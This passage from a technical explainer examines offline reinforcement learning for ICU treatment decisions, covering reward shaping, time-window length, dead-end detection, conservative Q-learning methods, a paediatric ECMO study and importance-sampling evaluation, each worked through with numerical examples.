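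The algorithm could also make this mistake with any of several actions, because it compares them all and takes the highest value. If 20 of the 25 actions are this rare and this harmful, the chance that at least one of them has five survivors out of five is 97%. The error then spreads to earlier decisions, because the update for the previous window uses the highest Q-value in this state. That value is 15 when it should be 9, so whatever the doctors did to bring patients to this state looks better than it was. DeepEN reduces this overestimation by using one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value, but the estimate is still based on only five patients.

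*medR* calls the result "superstitious learning". The psychologist B. F. Skinner had fed pigeons at fixed intervals and used the word "superstition" for their habit of repeating whatever they happened to be doing when the food arrived.

### Rewards during treatment

Intermediate rewards shorten the distance between a decision and its feedback, but they can also change which policy is best. There is one form that provably doesn't. Choose any function Φ of the patient's state, called a potential, and in each window add

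$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The same expression appeared earlier as a reason why researchers can't recover a unique reward from clinicians' behaviour. Here it is useful. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged, and the reason is visible when the added rewards are summed over a stay:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

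Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero at the end of the record, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the patient's condition on arrival and so cannot be changed by treatment.

Let Φ be minus the SOFA score, with γ = 0.9. The table compares the woman's actual course with one in which she got much worse:

| SOFA in windows 1, 2, 3 | Added rewards | Discounted total |
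|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 7 | −0.1, +2.7, +7 | 8 |
| 8, 15, 12 | −5.5, +4.2, +12 | 8 |

In the second course, the algorithm gets an immediate penalty for the first window, but the total is the same. The final reward only cancels the earlier penalties, although it looks perverse to add 20 points when a patient dies with a score of 20. Leaving out this reward breaks the guarantee.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, and it can help a neural network that would otherwise settle on a poor approximation, but it adds no evidence about which treatment works. If the algorithm keeps its Q-values in a table and runs until they stop changing, the added rewards shift all the Q-values in a state by the same amount, including the wrong ones, so their ranking stays the same. The algorithm therefore learns the same policy from the same records as it would without shaping, even where that policy picks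 a dose only because the five patients who received it happened to do well.

### Why the usual bonuses are different

Most intermediate rewards in sepsis studies don't have this form. The bonus that Raghu and colleagues gave for a falling SOFA score comes close, but it lacks the factor γ and the final term that would cancel the last potential, so the total depends on the patient's last recorded score. The reward therefore favors a low final score as well as survival. They also gave a penalty of 0.025 for an unchanged score. A patient who stays at 5 for two windows receives a total of −0.05, while one who goes from 5 to 6 and back receives 0 before discounting, despite having been worse for a while.

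The lactate bonus rewards a slow fall in lactate more than a fast one of the same size. The bonus for each window is −2 tanh(*x*), where *x* is the change in lactate and tanh is a function that flattens out at 1 and −1. This limits the bonus in any one window to 2 points, but not the sum over several. A fall of 4 mmol/L in a single window earns 2.0 points, while the same fall spread evenly over four windows earns 6.1, about three times as much. If lactate jumps by 4 and then falls by 1 per window, it returns to its starting level after four windows, but the policy has gained 4.1 points, more than a quarter of the reward for survival.

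*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) still uses this bonus, applying the same formula to sepsis. For patients on ventilators, it adds one bonus for each step when oxygen saturation is between 94% and 98%, and another when mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80 mm Hg. These bonuses reward each step spent in range rather than reaching the range, so the total is four times as large for a patient who stays in range on the ventilator for 20 steps as for one who comes off after five.

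A reward that isn't potential-based can be appropriate, since researchers who care about more than survival have to change the objective somehow. It becomes a problem when they add a bonus only to speed up learning and don't notice that they have also changed the objective.

### How large the bonuses should be

*DeepEN* gives intermediate rewards for three blood measurements that respond to feeding at different speeds. It measures glucose over the next 4 hours, phosphate 8 to 16 hours later and sodium 12 to 24 hours later. Rewarding the next sodium result would credit the latest feed with a change that began the day before. The reward for each measurement is highest in the middle of its normal range and zero at the edge, and outside the range it becomes an increasingly steep penalty. A scaling factor then sets the total of these rewards over a typical stay as a fraction of the 15 points given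 for survival.

| Intermediate total, as share of survival reward | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1% ± 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 19.2% ± 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 18.8% ± 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 19.5% ± 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 21.2% ± 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 22.0% ± 1.2 |
| Clinicians' policy | 22.8% ± 1.3 |

When the reward was survival alone, the learned policy was hardly distinguishable from the clinicians', as one would expect if a single label per stay is too little to learn from. Modest bonuses helped, but the gain had disappeared at a bonus of 0.5. The three best settings are within each other's margins of error, so the table supports a small bonus in general better than it supports 0.2 specifically.

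DeepEN converted values into mortality with a curve fitted to past patients, as Yu and Huang did, so its death rates are open to the same doubt. If the researchers chose the weight by comparing these same figures, the study's headline result of 18.8% will also be somewhat optimistic, because it is the best of six.

### Mortality as judge instead of teacher

*medR*, published in February 2026, argues that the reward should measure physiological progress instead of survival, with mortality used only to choose among candidate rewards. It considers survival too noisy to learn from because robust patients survive poor decisions and very sick ones die despite good decisions. Doctors also don't know the outcome when they choose a dose.

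A language model first selects the measurements that matter for the disease and then writes several reward functions, all with this structure:

$$R = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \text{cost of the dose}$$

Here Φ is a health score that is higher when measurements are near normal, gives less weight to old measurements and shrinks as the stay goes on. The researchers test each candidate on recorded courses of treatment by checking whether its total reward correlates with a mixture of survival and a stable SOFA score, with having recent measurements, and with improvement achieved at low doses. They choose the candidate that offers the best compromise among the three.

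The cancellation that makes shaping safe causes a problem here because the shaping terms are not added to a survival reward. Mid-stay progress cancels out, leaving the final health score minus the penalties for all the doses. If the final score were set to zero, as the guarantee requires, only the penalties would remain and the best policy would be to give no treatment. If the final score keeps its value, the policy is rewarded for good measurements in the last window at the lowest dose, which is a narrower goal than progress throughout the stay.

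The results are also mixed. On the scale described earlier, where a language model wrote the scoring function, medR's best sepsis policy scored −12.4, compared with −13.1 for a plain SOFA reward, and the two intervals overlap. medR did clearly better than the older rewards on ventilator settings. In dialysis dosing for 857 patients, it scored −34.7, compared with −35.0 for the mortality-only reward.

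medR also had a language model assign the credit itself. GPT-OSS-20B read each patient's whole course, including the outcome, and divided +15 or −15 among the steps it considered crucial. The resulting policies matched what clinicians did for surviving patients less often than medR's own, 51% against 66% for dialysis doses. medR concludes that language models can't do this job, but its own value estimates don't really support that. In sepsis these policies scored −17.9, far above the −45.3 for mortality alone, and on ventilator settings they beat every hand-written reward. GPT-OSS-20B is also a small model, well behind current ones. Hindsight is the more lasting objection, since a model that knows the patient died can find a fatal step in any record.

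The deeper risk in medR's approach is optimizing a proxy, a measure that stands in for what people care about. Its check shows that patients with high rewards tended to survive under their doctors' care. An optimizer searches for other ways to raise the reward, and the check doesn't show that those would save anyone. In 2004, López and colleagues reported a septic shock trial of 546C88, a drug that raises blood pressure by blocking the production of nitric oxide. Blood pressure rose as intended, but 59% of the treated patients died within 28 days, compared with 49% on placebo. A reward based on blood pressure would have favoured the drug. Keeping survival as the largest part of the reward, as DeepEN does, at least gives a treatment like that some penalty.

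### The length of a time step

Researchers divide a patient's record into time windows, and the window length affects both the number of decisions in the record and how much the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. With γ = 0.99, a reward 72 hours away is 18 steps away in four-hour windows and keeps 83% of its weight. In hourly windows it is 72 steps away and keeps 48%. Shortening the window without adjusting γ therefore makes the algorithm give less weight to later outcomes. To keep the weights the same, the hourly factor would have to be the fourth root of 0.99, about 0.9975.

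In November 2025 Sun and Tang published what they describe as the first systematic comparison of time-step sizes in sepsis. They compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same patients, scaled the dose levels to match, and tested every policy on data divided at each of the four step sizes. On hourly data, for example, a policy with four-hour steps repeats its dose for four rows. The reward for survival was 100 and the evaluation applied no discount, so each policy's value can be read as an estimated survival percentage. The clinicians' estimated survival was 94.1%.

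| Step size of policy | Value on hourly data | Effective sample size | Value on four-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that one-hour and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable policies overall, but the evidence is thin. On hourly data the interval for the one-hour policy runs from 93.5 to 97.9, which includes the clinicians' figure, and on four-hour data the step sizes are practically tied. When a neural network was used to model the clinicians' choices, the eight-hour policy had the highest value on hourly data, though with an effective sample size of only 16. The policies also discounted later rewards differently, because Sun and Tang trained them all with γ = 0.99 per step. A reward 80 hours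 away kept 45% of its weight in the one-hour version and 90% in the eight-hour version. The study does show that the four-hour window, which nearly everyone copied from the AI Clinician, has no demonstrated advantage.

### Cause and effect in one window

Long windows can also put events in the wrong order. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure averages 72 mm Hg between eight o'clock and noon. Over the next four hours, the chart shows this:

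| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Pressure 70 |
| 13:15 | Pressure 50 |
| 13:20 | Nurse starts a vasopressor |
| 14:00 | Pressure 68 |
| 15:30 | Pressure 72 |

The average for the window is 65. If researchers take the state and the action from the same window, the row shows a patient with an acceptable pressure who received a vasopressor. The average hides the reading of 50 that prompted the treatment, and it includes the drug's effect in the state that supposedly led to the treatment. A policy used at the bedside would have to choose the dose before that effect existed.

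*Off by a beat: the effects of temporal misalignment in reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2026) is about this problem. The usual correction, which Sun and Tang's study uses, is to pair each action with the measurements from the previous window.

The correction introduces another error. The row for this patient now starts with a pressure of 72, then a vasopressor, then a pressure of 65, as if the drug had lowered the blood pressure of a stable patient. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured how often such reversals occur with insulin infusions in MIMIC-IV. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same window, their apparent order was reversed in more than 70% of cases. Wider windows made the problem worse.

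Frost and colleagues tested the effect of cutting records into regular time windows, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes that American regulators accept in place of animal tests. A simulated clinician treated 30 virtual patients at irregular times. The researchers trained two reinforcement learning algorithms and an imitation algorithm on those records, both with the original times and with regular windows, then tested the policies on the virtual patients. Every policy trained on four-hour windows did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original times. Fitted Q-evaluation on the windowed records had predicted results 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. It could not detect the problem because the records it used had the same distortion as the training data.

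The simulation may exaggerate the damage. Its decisions came at random times, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, and it included far fewer measurements than an intensive care chart. But the reversed pairs came from real patients, and 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed had divided their data into regular intervals.

A larger database would not fix this. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, study records that merge different patient histories. For each action, they take the ratio of the new policy's probability of choosing it to the clinicians' probability. They prove that if this ratio differs between merged histories, the data can't determine the new policy's value, however many patients there are. An average of 65 merges the patient who crashed to 50 with one who stayed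 at 65 all afternoon, whom doctors would have treated very differently.

An alternative is to keep the real decision times. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapt offline learning to irregular intervals. In a semi-Markov model the target for an update becomes

$$r + \gamma^{\Delta} \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

where Δ is the time until the next decision. With γ = 0.99 per hour, the next state's value counts for 99.5% if the doctor returns after half an hour and 94% if she returns after six hours. In the diabetes simulation, policies trained this way on the original times beat the simulated clinician. Only one of the 50 studies in the review had modelled irregular decision times explicitly.

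### Learning from deaths what to avoid

If the records are too sparse to show which treatment is best, they may still show which treatments are dangerous. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead-end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does afterwards. The aim is to find treatments that lead there and avoid them in proportion to the danger. They call this the security condition:

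$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1-\lambda$$

The left side is the probability that action *a* leads to a dead-end plus the probability that it leads immediately to death. If the sum is at least 80%, the policy may choose that action at most 20% of the time.

Nobody can observe these probabilities directly, so Fatemi and colleagues obtain them from two separate learning problems, both without discounting. In one, the only reward is −1 for death. The resulting Q-value, with the sign reversed, is the lowest achievable probability of death after a given action, assuming the best possible care from then on. In the other, the only reward is +1 for recovery, which provides a check on the first. They prove that a policy satisfies the security condition if it never chooses an action with a probability above

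$$1 + Q_D^{*}(s,a)$$

where $Q_D^{*}$ is the Q-value from the problem that counts deaths. If 60% of patients would die after an action even with perfect later care, the limit is 40%.

This condition works poorly as a rule for choosing treatment for the sickest patients. If the safest option still carries a 60% risk, the policy may use it only 40% of the time and must choose riskier options the rest of the time. In a true dead-end, the limit is zero for every action, including doing nothing. The condition makes more sense as a source of warnings, which is how Fatemi and colleagues use it.

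They applied it to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using four-hour windows and the usual 25 actions, and held out 2,942 patients for testing. A red flag meant an estimated risk of death above 25% in the first problem and an estimated chance of recovery below 75% in the second. Among patients who died, the method flagged more than 12% of treatments as harmful 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. About a third of those who died had red flags lasting more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

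A threshold of 25% is far below certain death, so a red flag identifies high risk rather than a dead-end as defined. The low false positive rates can also mislead, because survivors outnumbered deaths by more than nine to one. Fatemi and colleagues report that 2.7% of patients who died had entered a dead-end up to 48 hours beforehand, with false alarms in 0.2% of survivors. In the test group of 282 deaths and 2,660 survivors, those rates mean about eight correct alarms and five false ones, so about five of every 13 patients whom the method marked as beyond saving survived.

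The evidence that treatment pushed patients into dead-ends comes from 151 test patients with enough data before and after their first flag. The 74 who died and the 77 who lived had similar SOFA scores and estimated risks before the flag, but diverged afterwards. The estimates began to worsen four to eight hours before the flag, as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors, and several other actions had lower estimated risks than those the doctors chose. The two groups may still have differed in ways that doctors could see but the chart did not record, so their similar averages do not prove, as Fatemi and colleagues claim, that the groups were not inherently different. Doctors also give more fluids and vasopressors when a patient is deteriorating rapidly, so the increase may have been a response to the decline rather than its cause.

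End-of-life decisions can also distort what the network learns. The study counts a death from the last record before it, which may be the point where staff disconnected life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. If doctors usually withdraw support from patients in a certain condition, nearly all of those patients die, and the network learns that the condition is hopeless even if some would have lived with more treatment. A red flag could then encourage doctors to withdraw support from the next such patient, whose death would seem to confirm the flag. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny a patient treatment.

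## Learning about treatments that were rarely given

In most patient states, clinicians rarely gave most of the 25 possible treatments. Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, studied ICU-Sepsis, a public test environment that other researchers built from MIMIC-III. It sorts patients into 713 states, which with 25 treatments makes 17,825 state-treatment combinations. Only 2,238 of these occurred more than 20 times in the records, or about three treatments per state. A learning algorithm still has to estimate values for the rest, and the ones it chooses are usually ones it has overestimated.

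### Four patients against a thousand

Suppose 80% of patients in some state survive whichever of two doses they receive. With a reward of +15 for survival and −15 for death, and no discount, both doses are worth 9. Clinicians gave the usual dose to 1,000 patients, so its estimate will almost certainly be close to 9. They gave the other dose to four patients, and its estimate can take only five values:

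| Survivors, of four | Chance | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41% | 15 |
| 3 | 41% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 15% | 0 |
| 1 | 2.6% | −7.5 |
| 0 | 0.2% | −15 |

These values average 9, so the estimate for the rare dose is unbiased. Bias enters when the algorithm chooses the dose with the higher estimate. It picks the rare dose 41% of the time, with an estimate of 15, and otherwise picks the usual dose, with an estimate of about 9. The estimate for the chosen dose therefore averages about 11.5, although neither dose is worth more than 9. Low estimates for the rare dose don't offset this, because the algorithm then picks the usual dose.

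An algorithm learning to play a video game would correct this mistake by trying the rare action and finding that it was no better than the others, but an algorithm learning only from hospital records can't try the action, so the mistake remains.

The problem is worse for an action with no records. A neural network still produces a value for it, based on whatever similar cases were in its training data. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) used the term "extrapolation error" for an algorithm's assigning unrealistic values to combinations of state and action that the data do not contain. They demonstrated it with a simulated one-legged robot. Two copies of an algorithm learned from the same stream of data, but only one chose the robot's movements. The other did much worse in every trial. When they instead trained the algorithm on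 a million steps from an expert, it soon learned to choose movements the expert never made, and its value estimates grew without limit.

### Two failures from 2018

Gottesman and colleagues' policies showed this kind of error when they recommended minimal treatment for the sickest sepsis patients. If 60% of those patients died after aggressive treatment, that treatment would have an estimated value of −3. If the data include no untreated patients in that state, an algorithm that starts every Q-value at 0 leaves the value of withholding treatment at 0, which is higher. A neural network can also rate withholding treatment higher by generalizing from the good results of untreated patients who were only mildly ill.

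The problem in Gottesman and colleagues' other example had a different cause. They trained an algorithm to decide only when to intubate, or put a tube into the windpipe so that a ventilator can take over breathing. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could recommend. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its choices, the overuse disappeared. Intubation is common in intensive care, so a shortage of records was probably not the cause, and the methods below would not have helped.

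### Choosing only among recorded actions

Batch-constrained Q-learning deals with rare actions by ruling them out. The original version was for continuous actions such as a robot's movements. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, adapted it to a fixed list of actions, which suits dose ranges. A model first learns to imitate the clinicians, giving an estimated probability $\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)$ for each action in each state. The algorithm then picks the action with the highest Q-value among those that pass this test:

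$$\frac{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\max_{a'}\hat\pi_b(a'\mid s)} > \tau$$

Here τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The dose that four patients received has a ratio of 4/1,000, or 0.004, so a threshold of 0.1 excludes it. The algorithm applies the same test to the next state when it updates its Q-values, which stops an inflated value there from spreading to earlier decisions. The method is ordinary Q-learning when τ is 0 and imitates the clinicians when τ is 1.

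The test uses a ratio rather than a number of patients, though, so a treatment can pass with very few records. If six patients in an unusual state received one dose and four received another, the second dose has a ratio of 4/6, or 0.67, which passes most thresholds.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested the method on Atari games, using 10 million recorded moves by a partly trained player. It beat the other offline algorithms and did at least as well as that player did with its random moves removed. They likened its learning to that of a strong imitation algorithm and conceded that only matching the original player is often unsatisfactory.

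### Lowering the estimates

Conservative Q-learning leaves every action available but lowers the estimates that have little data behind them. In the version that Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested most, the algorithm chooses Q-values that make this expression as small as possible on average over the records:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\hat\pi_b}\big[Q(s,a')\big]\Big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2$$

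The last part is the usual squared error, where *y* is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The part in large brackets is the penalty, and α sets its strength. The penalty's first term is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so it pulls down whichever estimate is highest. The second term pulls up the estimate for each action in proportion to how often clinicians took it.

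If all four patients on the rare dose survived by chance, the plain estimates would be 15 for the rare dose and 9 for the usual one. With α = 0.1, the expression is smallest when the rare dose has a value of 8.1 and the usual dose 9.0, so the algorithm picks the usual dose. If 40 patients had received the rare dose and all had survived, its value would fall only to 12.6, and the algorithm would still pick it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes recorded actions as "anchored" by the squared error. The squared error does not anchor actions without records, so the penalty can lower their values freely.

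Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy will very probably not exceed its true value. With more records, α can be smaller. But the penalty lowers the estimate equally whether four patients survived by luck or because the treatment was excellent.

### Leaving unseen actions out of the calculation

Ordinary Q-learning searches for the best action in the next state, including among actions nobody took. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) avoid this search in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. Their algorithm estimates Q-values only for recorded actions, then summarizes each state by a number *V* between the average and the maximum of those Q-values.

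That number is an expectile. To find it, the algorithm minimizes a squared error that counts Q-values above *V* more heavily than those below. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, *V* is the ordinary average. As the upper weight approaches 1, *V* approaches the highest Q-value among recorded actions. In the running example, where 1,000 patients received a dose valued at 9 and four received one valued at 15, the results are:

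| Weight on higher Q-values | Value passed to the previous decision |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.02 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 10.7 |
| Ordinary Q-learning (maximum) | 15 |

Kostrikov and colleagues calculate *V* from Q-values instead of from individual patients' results. Each Q-value averages over the patients who received that action, so one patient's good luck can't make a risky action look good. But if only four patients received the action, it can still look good because all four were lucky.

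The final policy imitates the clinicians but weights each recorded choice by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$. When β is 0, this is plain imitation, and the policy gives the rare dose 0.4% of the time. That rises to 7% when β is 0.5 and 62% when β is 1. The method protects well against actions that nobody took, but its protection against actions that only a few patients received depends on β.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, reports that implicit Q-learning on sepsis records ended up imitating the recorded decisions, and that subtracting a penalty for distance from the nearest recorded cases restored some improvement. But the improvement is tiny and is estimated using the algorithm's own Q-values.

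### How far the methods stay within the records

Alif and colleagues applied versions of all three methods to ICU-Sepsis, counting an action as rare if it occurred at most 20 times in a state. The records can't show what rare actions do, so the table gives survival both if rare actions work like the average of the common ones in that state and if they always kill the patient.

| Policy | Chance of at least one rare action per stay | Survival if rare actions are average | Survival if rare actions are fatal |
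|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 1.5% | 79.1% | 78.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning | 3.6% | 78.5% | 76.2% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 13.3% | 80.2% | 70.5% |
| Clinicians' policy | 47.6% | 78.2% | 41.6% |
| Random doses | 98.9% | 78.0% | 0.8% |

Under the first assumption, the benchmark's default, random dosing looks about as good as the clinicians' care. That is one reason Alif and colleagues want researchers to report a range for each policy instead of a single value. The assumption that rare actions are fatal is deliberately extreme, but it shows how much each estimate depends on treatments with little data.

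The clinicians used a rare action in nearly half of all stays. The three algorithms therefore keep to common treatments more than the doctors whose decisions they learned from. Some of the doctors' unusual choices were presumably mistakes, but others must have been sensible responses to unusual patients.

### Falling back on the clinicians

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) introduced in a paper of the same name, uses an actual count. It works like this:

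1. Count how often clinicians took each action in each state.
2. If the count is below a threshold, keep the clinicians' own probability for that action.
3. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest Q-value.

Suppose clinicians choose among five doses with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3% and 1%, and the last two fall below the threshold. The new policy still gives those two doses 3% and 1% of the time. The remaining 96% of the time, it gives whichever of the first three looks best. If every dose is below the threshold, the policy uses the clinicians' probabilities for all five.

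Laroche and colleagues proved that, with high probability, such a policy is at most slightly worse than the one it started from. Hospitals never write down their clinicians' policy, but *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) showed that a version of the guarantee still holds when researchers estimate that policy from the same data. But the proof requires far more data than any hospital has. With 713 states, 25 actions and γ = 0.95, limiting the possible loss to five percentage points of survival would take hundreds of millions of records for each combination of state and action. Researchers instead pick a threshold that seems reasonable, so the formal guarantee no longer means much.

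### Children on ECMO

Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues applied this method to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), a treatment with very few records, in *Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (November 2026). An ECMO machine takes over for failing lungs or a failing heart by pumping blood out of the body, adding oxygen, removing carbon dioxide and returning the blood. Staff have to keep adjusting it, and the children who need it are at risk of brain injury. An international registry recorded only 2,394 paediatric uses in 2021.

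The study covered 78 children, whose average age was 4.7 years, and just over 6,000 hours of treatment. Each hour, the policy chooses whether to raise, lower or maintain each of four settings: the machine's blood flow, its oxygen flow, its oxygen concentration and the ventilator's oxygen concentration. The reward is the change in a stability score, which measures how far eight variables such as blood pressure and lactate are from target ranges that clinicians chose. A new or persistent brain injury subtracts a further 5 to 10 points, and recovery from one adds 5.

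The researchers sorted the children's conditions into 100 clusters and treated a choice as supported if it occurred at least 5, 10 or 15 times in a cluster. They compared the resulting policies with unconstrained Q-learning and with pure imitation, using fitted Q-evaluation to estimate each policy's value on children left out of training:

| Policy | Estimated value | Disagreement with clinicians |
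|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| At least 5 records | −3.04 | 20% |
| At least 10 records | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 records | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

With a threshold of 5, the constrained policy gained 1.28 points over imitation, about a third of the unconstrained policy's apparent gain. Some of that larger gain is probably not real, because fitted Q-evaluation also has to estimate values for actions with few records and can overrate the same choices that the algorithm overrated. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues prefer the threshold of 5 because it scores best on a measure that combines estimated value with agreement. That measure favours a compromise by design, so the score is not independent evidence that the policy is better for children.

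Support is also weaker here than the thresholds suggest. Each record is one hour of treatment, so five records may be five consecutive hours from one child. The researchers count each setting separately, so a policy could change all four at once to a combination that no clinician tried. The study kept only the first 48 hours for children whose neurological scores stayed normal, but followed those with persistent or worsening injury until their last assessment. The later hours therefore come largely from injured children, which could make the settings typical of those hours look harmful.

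### The cost of caution

All these methods have a setting that moves the policy closer to past practice. Moving it closer makes the estimates more trustworthy, because more patients received the recommended treatments, but leaves less room for improvement. At the strictest setting, the algorithm copies the clinicians. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls conservatism the field's dominant design principle. *ALPACA* (2026), a paper on Alzheimer's disease, notes that keeping a policy close to clinicians' behaviour limits its ability to go beyond that behaviour.

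*Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used records of 1.3 million clinic visits by 71,863 people with diabetes in Singapore. At each visit the doctor could keep the prescription, change a dose or add one of ten kinds of drug. Doctors made no change at 51% of the visits where long-term blood sugar was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suspect that many of these patients needed stronger treatment and did not get it.

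| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Stronger treatment when above target |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | – | 40.3% |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 1.5% | 97.5% |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 62.5% | 37.8% |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Conservative, records rebalanced | 41.3% | 76.1% |

Ordinary Q-learning recommended stronger treatment for nearly everyone, which rarely matched the doctors' decisions. The cautious version with α = 1 strengthened treatment slightly less often than the doctors, so it reproduced the habit the researchers hoped to correct. Weakening the penalty changed this, as did rebalancing the data so that every action appeared equally often. However, rebalancing made records of the rarest action about 776 times as common, and the penalty treats those copies as evidence from new patients.

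With simulated patients, researchers can directly observe what happens under each policy. In *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a sepsis simulator based on MIMIC-III, a version of conservative Q-learning brought ten test patients to an average SOFA score of 5.8 after 96 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary Q-learning. Both had learned from data on the same individual patients. The policy that produced the data reached 5.2, so the conservative version avoided most of the harm done by ordinary Q-learning but did not improve on the original policy.

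Other benchmarks can't measure how much an algorithm loses by avoiding rare treatments. In ICU-Sepsis, a rare action is either an average of the common ones or fatal, so it can never be better than the best common one. Alif and colleagues prove that an algorithm restricted to common actions therefore loses nothing in this benchmark, even if a rare treatment would save real patients' lives.

### Biases that caution does not remove

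These methods protect against estimates based on too few patients, but not against confounding by indication, which also affects treatments that thousands of patients received. In the earlier example of 1,000 invented patients, 500 were treated and 500 were not, and an algorithm without data on severity valued treatment at 5.1 and withholding it at 9.6. Batch-constrained Q-learning allows both actions, and a conservative penalty with α = 0.1 changes the values only to 5.2 and 9.5. There are also more than enough records for the fallback method to replace the doctors' policy with one that treats nobody, although the treatment works.

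These methods also don't correct a poorly chosen reward. A reward based only on blood pressure still favours high doses of vasopressor, and doctors have given those doses often enough to pass any reasonable threshold. The ECMO reward has no separate term for death, so requiring 15 records instead of 5 makes the policy more cautious about oxygen settings but does not add a child's survival to the reward.

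## Estimating the value of an untried treatment policy

The direct way to find a newly learned policy's value is to use it to choose doses for new patients, but few hospitals would agree to that without evidence that it is at least as good as current care. Researchers look for this evidence in old records, using off-policy evaluation. Even if the state includes every confounder and clinicians sometimes gave similar patients the doses the new policy would choose, the estimate may depend on a handful of patients.

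### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling keeps the recorded outcomes but changes how much each patient counts. The more likely the new policy would have been to give a patient the same doses as the clinicians did, the more her outcome counts.

The exact weight comes from the probability of the patient's whole record, *H*. Under any policy, this is the chance of her starting condition, multiplied by the policy's probability of each dose and by the chance of each response to a dose. The weight is the record's probability under the new policy π divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy $\pi_b$. The starting condition and the responses cancel, because a body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it:

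$$w(H)=\frac{P_{\pi}(H)}{P_{b}(H)}=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Researchers therefore don't need to know how patients respond to treatment. The value of the new policy becomes an average over patients whom the clinicians treated:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R]=\sum_H P_{\pi}(H)\,R(H)=\sum_H P_b(H)\,w(H)\,R(H)=\mathbb{E}_b[\,wR\,]$$

To estimate it, researchers need each patient's doses and total reward, and the probability of those doses under both policies. They multiply each reward by its weight and take the average. Here are four invented patients with two decisions each, +100 for survival, −100 for death and no discount:

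| Patient | Clinicians' probability of the doses given | New policy's probability of the same doses | Weight | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.6 × 4 = 6.4 | +100 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.1 | 1.6 × 0.2 = 0.32 | +100 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4 | −100 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | −100 |

The estimate is (640 + 32 − 40 − 8) / 4 = 156, although no policy can earn more than 100. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning its estimates would be right on average over many groups of patients, but the estimate from any one group can be far off.

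Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}=\frac{624}{7.2}\approx 87$$

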